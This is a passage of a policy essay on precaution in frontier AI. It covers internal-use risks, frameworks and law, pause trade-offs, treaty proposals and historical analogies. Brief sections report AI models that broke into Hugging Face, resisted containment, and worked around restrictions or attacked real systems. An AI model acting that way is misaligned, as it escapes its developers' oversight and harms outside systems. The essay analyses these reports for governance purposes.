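A threshold for release does not protect against a model that is dangerous while its developer tests or uses it. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products, which it had not applied to its own experiments, would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The company had monitored staff use and major training runs, but not every run in which a model could use tools.

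On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The report doesn't give the number who held each view, and employees can be wrong. But they had seen the models, and OpenAI had already shelved one for related reasons.

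Employees were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would prevent misuse by the public and keep copies of the weights out of circulation, but it would not protect anyone from a model that escapes during training. It could even increase the danger, because a company that cannot sell its best model can still use it to design the next one, with fewer outsiders able to examine either. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

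OpenAI's 2025 framework already covered part of the gap. Models rated Critical needed safeguards during development, and a model rated High in hacking needed protection against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A model rated High in biology mainly had to be secured against theft before internal use. Astra had to pass tests of its behaviour before OpenAI's staff could use it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

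Rules for these earlier stages need more outside supervision than rules for release, because only the company can see what happens in its own training runs. Once a model is public, customers and independent researchers notice when it misbehaves.

### What outside enforcement would change

Some of these promises already have legal force. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The framework must address catastrophic risks from developers' internal use of their models. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, far less than the cost of halting a frontier training run. CPO Magazine reports that New York and Illinois have also passed laws requiring such frameworks, and that the Illinois bill adds a yearly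 outside audit and a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety failures.

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI now has both a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal requirements, and a Preparedness Framework, which also covers practices that go beyond them. The instruction to halt at the Critical threshold is in the Preparedness Framework, so a regulator may find it harder to enforce. To avoid this, lawmakers would have to specify the minimum that such documents must contain, such as a threshold for each major danger, the safeguards required at that threshold, and the point at which work must stop.

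They could also control the timing of revisions. A developer could tighten its policy at any time, but would have to give six months' notice before loosening it, and could not loosen a threshold that one of its models was already approaching. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have argued in May 2025 that its insider requirement was impractical, but it would have had to release Opus 4 under the old requirement or wait.

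The largest benefit of shared thresholds would be to bind competitors. Anthropic's 2026 revision and OpenAI's clause on other companies both rest on the fear that a cautious developer will lose its place to a careless one. In its policy proposals, OpenAI supports international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan under which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before passing each agreed limit. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, and Astra did worse on this than its predecessor. The plan does not yet set the limit or define what would count as passing.

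Enforcement cannot supply a missing safeguard or make a weak test reliable. An inspector at OpenAI on August 7 would have found a model that might be Critical and no written standard for judging whether it was safe to continue. But an inspector with legal authority could have kept all work on Astra suspended until the standard existed and someone outside the company had examined it.

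## Choosing the measure, and the cost of acting too early

An order suspending all work on Astra would have carried risks too. Network defenders would have waited longer for a tool that finds flaws before attackers do, and a less careful developer might have taken the lead. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, bases a general objection on such trade-offs. He rejects the strong form of the principle, which requires governments to regulate any activity that might do harm until someone has shown it to be safe, because "it leads in no direction at all". Regulation might also do harm, and so might doing nothing. A regulator who holds back a new drug spares some patients its side effects and leaves others without treatment. If she applied the principle to every risk, it would rule out approving the drug, restricting it and doing nothing.

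Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people notice just some of the risks. They dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so they overlook benefits they never receive. They tend to think nature is safe and new technology is dangerous. They worry about risks that come easily to mind, picture the bad outcome without asking how likely it is, and miss the side effects of regulation.

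Somebody who has just read about the break-in at Hugging Face can imagine a rogue AI more easily than a patient who dies because a pause delayed a cure. Judging risks by how easily they come to mind can also mislead opponents of precaution, because nobody has ever seen a permanent loss of control.

Sunstein accepts that even a small chance of disaster can justify a large government expense, as with measures against terrorism. In a reply reported by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall objects that the paralysis argument rests on two assumptions: that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. The first is false for most versions of the principle, which require serious harm. People disagree about whether the second is true for AI.

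### Steel's test for a precaution

Some defenders of the precautionary principle tried to avoid paralysis by requiring a minimum of evidence before it applies. Steel notes that this fails whenever the side effects of the precaution meet the same minimum. Others suggested considering only the danger the precaution is meant to prevent. A surgeon prescribing antibiotics before an operation would then consider the risk of infection but ignore the risk of resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to ignore a plausible and significant harm just because the surgeon was trying to prevent a different one.

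Steel's own solution has two parts. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a measure must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly measure that passes this test. Steel's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If no version of the principle can consistently recommend a preventive war in those circumstances, the principle cannot justify the war. A rule that recommended invasion because Iraq might have terrible weapons would probably fail the consistency test, because the war might also have terrible results.

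Reducing carbon emissions passes more easily. As Neil Manson describes the argument in his review of Steel's book, climate change could cause severe suffering for many millions of people, while an effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050. Steel counts only the suffering as a catastrophe. Manson complains that Steel never explains what makes an economic loss catastrophic or how to compare it with a loss of health.

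Manson also worries about counting the same harm several times. Cautious scientists may report a danger to a cautious regulator, whom the government has already told to use a cautious rule. This could easily happen in AI policy. Suppose the testers, the developer and the regulator each halve the ability threshold they are given, unaware that the others do the same. The final threshold will be an eighth of the dangerous level. If ability doubles every six months, they will act 18 months earlier than the measurements alone would justify.

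### Could a pause itself bring catastrophe?

Suppose governments ask every frontier developer to stop training more capable models for five years. To apply Steel's test, they have to look for catastrophes that the pause might cause. Several are conceivable:

- A pandemic could kill people whom better AI would have saved.
- A secret project or a careless rival could build the dangerous system first.
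- Developers could stockpile chips and better methods, so that ability jumps when the pause ends.
- Attempts to enforce the pause could start a war.
- The authority that enforces it could become a lasting tyranny.

During the delay, people would also die of illnesses that AI might have cured. Bostrom builds his model on these deaths. That loss is enormous, but humanity would still be able to change course.

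If a plausible mechanism is enough evidence, all five scenarios count, and so does loss of control. The rule would then both recommend and forbid the pause. Steel would adjust the standard of evidence until the rule gives one answer. A natural candidate is partial observation, which requires that some of the causal chain has already happened.

The five scenarios differ under that standard. Researchers have seen models work around restrictions and attack real systems, which are early steps towards loss of control. They have also seen that rivals are close behind the leaders. But a rival who continues during a pause mostly brings about the same danger the pause was meant to prevent. This makes the pause less useful, but it doesn't create a new catastrophe unless the rival is much more careless. A jump in ability is a real concern if chip production continues. Nobody has observed the early steps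 of a tyranny founded on an AI pause, although that is partly because nobody has tried such a pause.

The evidence that an attack on another country's facilities can escalate into war is better than the evidence that AI will permanently escape control, because governments have decades of experience with crises between nuclear powers. A pause that all the leading developers join therefore probably passes Steel's test, but a ban that one nuclear power enforces by bombing another's data centres probably does not.

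Likelihood matters as well as evidence. If a pause lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe from 5 to 3 per cent, it would be worthwhile only if it added less than two percentage points to the risk of comparable catastrophes from all other causes, including war and tyranny. Nobody can calculate these figures, but an advocate of a pause should be willing to estimate both the reduction in AI risk and the increase in other risks.

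### Measures ranked by how easily governments can undo them

A measure's efficiency depends on its annual cost and how long it stays in force after people discover that it was unnecessary. A monitoring programme that costs 1 unit a year and ends within a year wastes at most 1 unit, while a ban that costs 100 units a year and takes ten years to lift wastes 1,000. The table lists the measures that governments can most easily undo first.

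| Measure | How to undo it | Cost if the danger is not real | Weakness if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and incident reports | Stop collecting the information | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | Stops nothing by itself |
| Staged release | Let more customers in, within days | Late benefits and lost sales | Leaves out models still inside the company |
| Building the ability to halt | Leave it unused | Construction costs, and a power open to abuse | Somebody must still decide to use it |
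| Conditional pause | Lift it when the condition ends | Months or years of lost progress | The tests that trigger it may miss the danger |
| Prohibition | Repeal a law or treaty, then rebuild teams and factories | Possibly decades of lost benefits | Secret projects |

Steel's efficiency rule for choosing between measures applies only to those that achieve the aim, so being inexpensive and reversible is not enough. If the aim is to keep the risk below 1 per cent, monitoring that lowers it from 5 to 4 per cent fails, however little it costs. A conditional pause that lowered the risk to 0.8 per cent would be the better choice.

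Building the ability to halt AI development deserves more attention than it gets. This includes a register of AI chips, inspectors who know the data centres, and a legal power to suspend a training run. These take years to prepare, and much of the work would be useful even if no one ever ordered a halt. A government that has already prepared can stop development within days of a bad test result, instead of starting a 33-month legislative process. The main danger is that officials use the power against a company they dislike, so the law should set narrow grounds for using it and allow a quick appeal.

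A short pause can also be a step toward a longer one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that the United States could begin alone, because most frontier development happens there. They doubt that this would be enough, and think only a long, stable moratorium may leave time to solve the critical safety problems. But they expect political will and the number of people working on the remaining questions to grow during the short pause. This sequence is attractive because each step is easier to reverse than the next.

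### The treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, has warned about superintelligence for two decades. In November 2025, four of its researchers published the most detailed plan for stopping it, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper is a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The researchers regard even a 10 per cent chance of extinction as unacceptable and want to halt progress for as long as necessary, possibly decades.

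The draft limits training by the number of arithmetical operations, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Its main rules are these:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ on further training of an existing one.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present, and may use only methods on an approved list.
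- Within 120 days, countries must move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities open to monitoring. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would notice the rule.
- Researchers may not work on methods that advance AI towards superintelligence or would undermine the inspections.

Under the draft, the United States and China form the first executive council, which can act only when both agree, and either country can veto the technical staff's decisions. In an emergency, the staff can tighten a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The draft treats unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove what the developer intended.

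People could keep using existing models, and the staff could exempt activities such as medical research and self-driving cars. The draft is therefore much narrower than a ban on AI, though it would stop the largest companies from selling successively better general models.

The ban on research is the hardest part to accept, and Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about it either. They include it because, on past trends, the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 unmonitored chips can perform that many in about a week. Without limits on research, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

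The same trend has probably weakened the draft since its publication. In August 2025 the limit was slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art. If efficiency has kept improving threefold a year, 10²⁴ operations in December 2026 achieve what took more than 4 × 10²⁴ in August 2025. In that case, governments that signed the draft unchanged would now permit models as capable as DeepSeek-V3, which the limit was meant to prevent.

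Scher and colleagues give another reason not to wait. Once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments must control its use as well as limit training. Controlling use would take much more intrusive inspections. Employees' concerns about the strongest internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that such controls may already be necessary.

The halt would last until the danger has passed. Possible conditions for ending it include several years of success in *alignment* research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend; a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence; strong controls on misuse; and an internationally monitored project to continue the work. World leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft leaves these details open, which makes it easier to sign but leaves governments with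 much to dispute later.

### The conditional treaty and the Superintelligence Statement

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that would let AI development continue by default. Developers above a threshold of computing power would undergo audits of their models, security and governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

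This is much easier to reverse than MIRI's plan, and gives up less if the danger turns out to be small. Its weakness is that it depends on tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation is an immature science, and quote the British institute's view that it cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also report researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. He would first decide what evidence would convince a government to halt development, such as results from a controlled trial with real beginners, and then design a test that could provide it.

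The proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues review suggest thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. A low threshold covers many harmless models, while a high one may miss a dangerous model that uses computing power efficiently. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models, and a few add a third, above which all development would be banned.

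The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 has no threshold. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when both a broad scientific consensus holds that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports the project. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, including prominent AI researchers.

The Statement does not explain who would measure either condition. If 80 per cent of specialists thought a project safe and 20 per cent expected extinction, most people would probably not call that a consensus, but the text does not say. Engineers judge the safety of machines that nobody has built from theory and from experience with weaker systems, so critics go too far if they object that scientists could never agree about one. But a prohibition that also stopped research on weaker systems could make its own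 first condition harder to meet.

The text is short because its organisers wanted a demand that people with different politics could sign. It states an aim, and MIRI's treaty draft is one attempt to work out how governments could achieve it.

### What leaders said at the United Nations

On September 21, 2026, at the start of the UN General Assembly's main week, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and its 22 signatories, among them the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. They wanted AI to stay under human direction, and made three requests:

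- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with compulsory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

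Most of this belongs near the top of the table, among the measures that are easy to undo. The third request would help build the ability to halt, but calling a meeting does not itself stop a training run. Neither the United States nor China signed, as The Hague Insider reported in *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026).

Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) summarises the rest of the week for the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group he leads. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address, and Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They asked for international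 cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

Campaigners wanted much more. Aguirre called for licences before development and release, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to work on AI that improves itself. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". Judging by that week, a fair number of governments support monitoring and shared tests, but none of the leaders' reported proposals came close to a prohibition, and the country with most of the frontier developers opposes even a common framework.

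### Rivals, power and enforcement

Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause on its own because competitors would carry on. The MIRI researchers agree that a pause by one country would achieve little. In 2025 they estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. By December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind on one measure. The researchers estimate that an agreement between only the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years.

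Scher and colleagues would bring in all other countries through access to AI infrastructure, security guarantees and, if necessary, sanctions. This answers the objection in principle, but it depends on Washington and Beijing wanting the treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that the two governments did not want it in 2025, so they suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. Trump's speech suggests little has changed on the American side.

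Critics also fear that such a treaty would concentrate power. Two governments would hold a veto over advanced AI everywhere, and officials would track chips and interview researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Narrow legal authority, oversight by several countries and published records would reduce the risk of abuse.

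The strength of this argument depends on what would happen without the agreement. If superintelligence is close and its makers could control it, two governments checking each other may well be safer than one company. If it is decades away or impossible, the world would have accepted the surveillance for very little benefit. That is a good reason to give any such agreement an expiry date, so that governments have to renew it based on new evidence.

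Enforcement is the hardest of these problems. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. By their figures, 16 chips would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so a cheat with 1,000 hidden chips would need about 12 days and could break the treaty before anyone noticed.

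A training run could break the limit without producing superintelligence, though. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the July version of the FRONTIER Act begins to apply, would take the same 1,000 chips more than three years. The limit leaves a safety margin, which shrinks as methods improve.

The record of nuclear treaties is only partly encouraging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear states low, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has survived with nine nuclear powers so far, but on MIRI's view, a single failure with superintelligence would be catastrophic, so a treaty as effective as this one might still not be enough. The draft lets members escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting a project, which brings back the risk of war.

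### Resilience instead of restriction

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for prioritising *resilience*, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, over limiting who can build powerful AI. They think such limits are hard to enforce as training becomes cheaper. They also think limits leave everyone dependent on a few companies, so one flaw or stolen model can do damage everywhere. And if the limits fail, a society that relied on them will have neglected its other defences.

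One option is to strengthen the defences that an attack has to get past. A criminal can use AI to write a convincing email, but it still has to get through the recipient's filters, and the bank can still question the transfer. Someone who obtains a recipe for a virus still has to buy the genetic material, and suppliers can screen orders. These defences work regardless of who made the model, even if the developer ignores every treaty. Most would be worth having even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, so little would be wasted if the warnings turned out to be wrong.

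Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks take far fewer resources than defending against them. Biological weapons may be one example. Even where defenders will eventually win, as they may in cybersecurity, attackers can have the advantage for a time. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, so in that case restriction and resilience supported each other.

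Resilience also has a more basic limit, because people cannot recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control. The approach works well against misuse, accidents and open-weight models, but poorly against a system that prevents people from responding. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that such a system is speculative and that drastic restrictions would do real damage in the meantime. Governments can fund better defences without settling this disagreement, but they need to settle it before accepting a treaty like MIRI's.

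### How often have alarms been false?

For the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late lessons from early warnings*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner compared 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms with the scientific evidence. They found only four in which a government had clearly regulated a risk that did not exist: the 1976 US swine flu campaign, saccharin, food irradiation, and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In many of the others, the risk was real, scientists still had not settled the question, or nobody had regulated anything.

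Two of the four show how much the harm from a false alarm can vary. In the United States, saccharin mostly just had to carry a warning label, a requirement Congress removed in 2000. The American government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases.

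The share of false alarms, four out of 88 or less than 5 per cent, is not the rate at which precaution goes wrong, because Hansen and Tickner took their cases from critics' lists rather than a random sample of regulations. Some of the unsettled cases may yet turn out to be false alarms. Banning a harmless technology can also keep the mistake from being discovered, because if nobody uses the technology, nobody collects the evidence that it is safe. Classifying the cases also required judgement, and the study appeared in a publication whose main purpose was to collect examples of governments acting too late.

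Steel separately examined alleged cases of excessive precaution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he too found that there had often been no regulation, and that most of the actual restrictions were narrow, did little damage and were fairly easy to reverse. He thinks delay is the more common error because the people who profit from an activity now are better informed and organised than the people it may harm later.

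For AI, this record supports incident reports, audits and staged release, which resemble the measures Steel reviewed. It offers much less support for a halt of several decades, because almost none of the historical false alarms stopped a technology in which a large part of the economy was invested.

### Deaths from Japan's nuclear shutdown

After the Fukushima accident, Japan gradually shut down all its nuclear reactors, which had produced about 30 per cent of its electricity. Power companies bought fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. In a 2019 working paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi asked whether the higher prices caused deaths.

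They compared regions where electricity prices rose by different amounts because some had depended on nuclear power much more than others. Where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities. These cities have 28 per cent of the population, so the national figure would be around 4,600 if the effect was the same elsewhere. They cite about 1,230 deaths from the evacuation around the plant. Radiation has killed very few people, if any.

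This is good evidence that a precaution can do more harm than the accident that prompted it. It does not show that the shutdown was wrong overall, because the paper puts no value on any accidents it prevented. The paper also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, which would make the shutdown look worse. Many other things changed in Japan after the disaster, though the comparison between regions allows for some of them. The government might have avoided many of the deaths by helping poorer households with their heating bills.

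The Japanese case applies best to switching off AI that people already rely on, which would cause more deaths as dependence grows. It applies less well to a pause in training new models, because existing services would continue. A training pause harms people who would have benefited from later improvements. An estimate of that harm has to include them, even though statisticians won't be able to identify them in death records.

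### Asilomar and the Montreal Protocol

The gene-splicing moratorium of the 1970s is the usual example of scientists stopping in time. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria that did not already have them. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years as the danger seemed smaller.

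The moratorium did little harm even if the alarm was false, because it covered a short list of experiments, lasted about seven months and ended with a meeting that had a specific question to answer. An AI pause could share all three features. OpenAI's two-week halt to some of its training was also short and limited, though no outside meeting decided when it could end.

The politics are much less alike. The biotechnology industry hardly existed in 1974, whereas frontier AI companies have shareholders, enormous data centres and rivals a few months behind. Asilomar's rules also came from the scientists themselves, and critics at the time objected that the public had little say. The Superintelligence Statement demands public support, so it would not allow a process that gave the public so little say.

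The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that countries can restrict a profitable industry worldwide. Governments signed it before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole over Antarctica. The first version only required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As the evidence improved, governments strengthened the treaty, and by 1992 they had agreed that industrial countries would end production almost completely by 1996. Every member of the UN has since joined. The treaty restricts trade with non-members, and a fund helps poorer countries pay to comply. Scher and colleagues note that the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to meet US obligations under the treaty.

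An AI treaty could borrow the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, its fund and its practice of starting modestly, but it would lack other advantages. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, while specialised medical or scientific AI would replace only part of what a general model offers. CFCs also leave traces in the air, so when someone began producing one illegally in the 2010s, scientists detected the emissions at monitoring stations and traced much of them to eastern China. A hidden training run leaves no such trace, although a large one uses a conspicuous amount of electricity.

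The ozone layer could also withstand delay. It is slowly recovering, even though governments acted 13 years after the first scientific warning and took another five to move from a 50 per cent cut to a near-complete phase-out. If AI ability doubled every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years.
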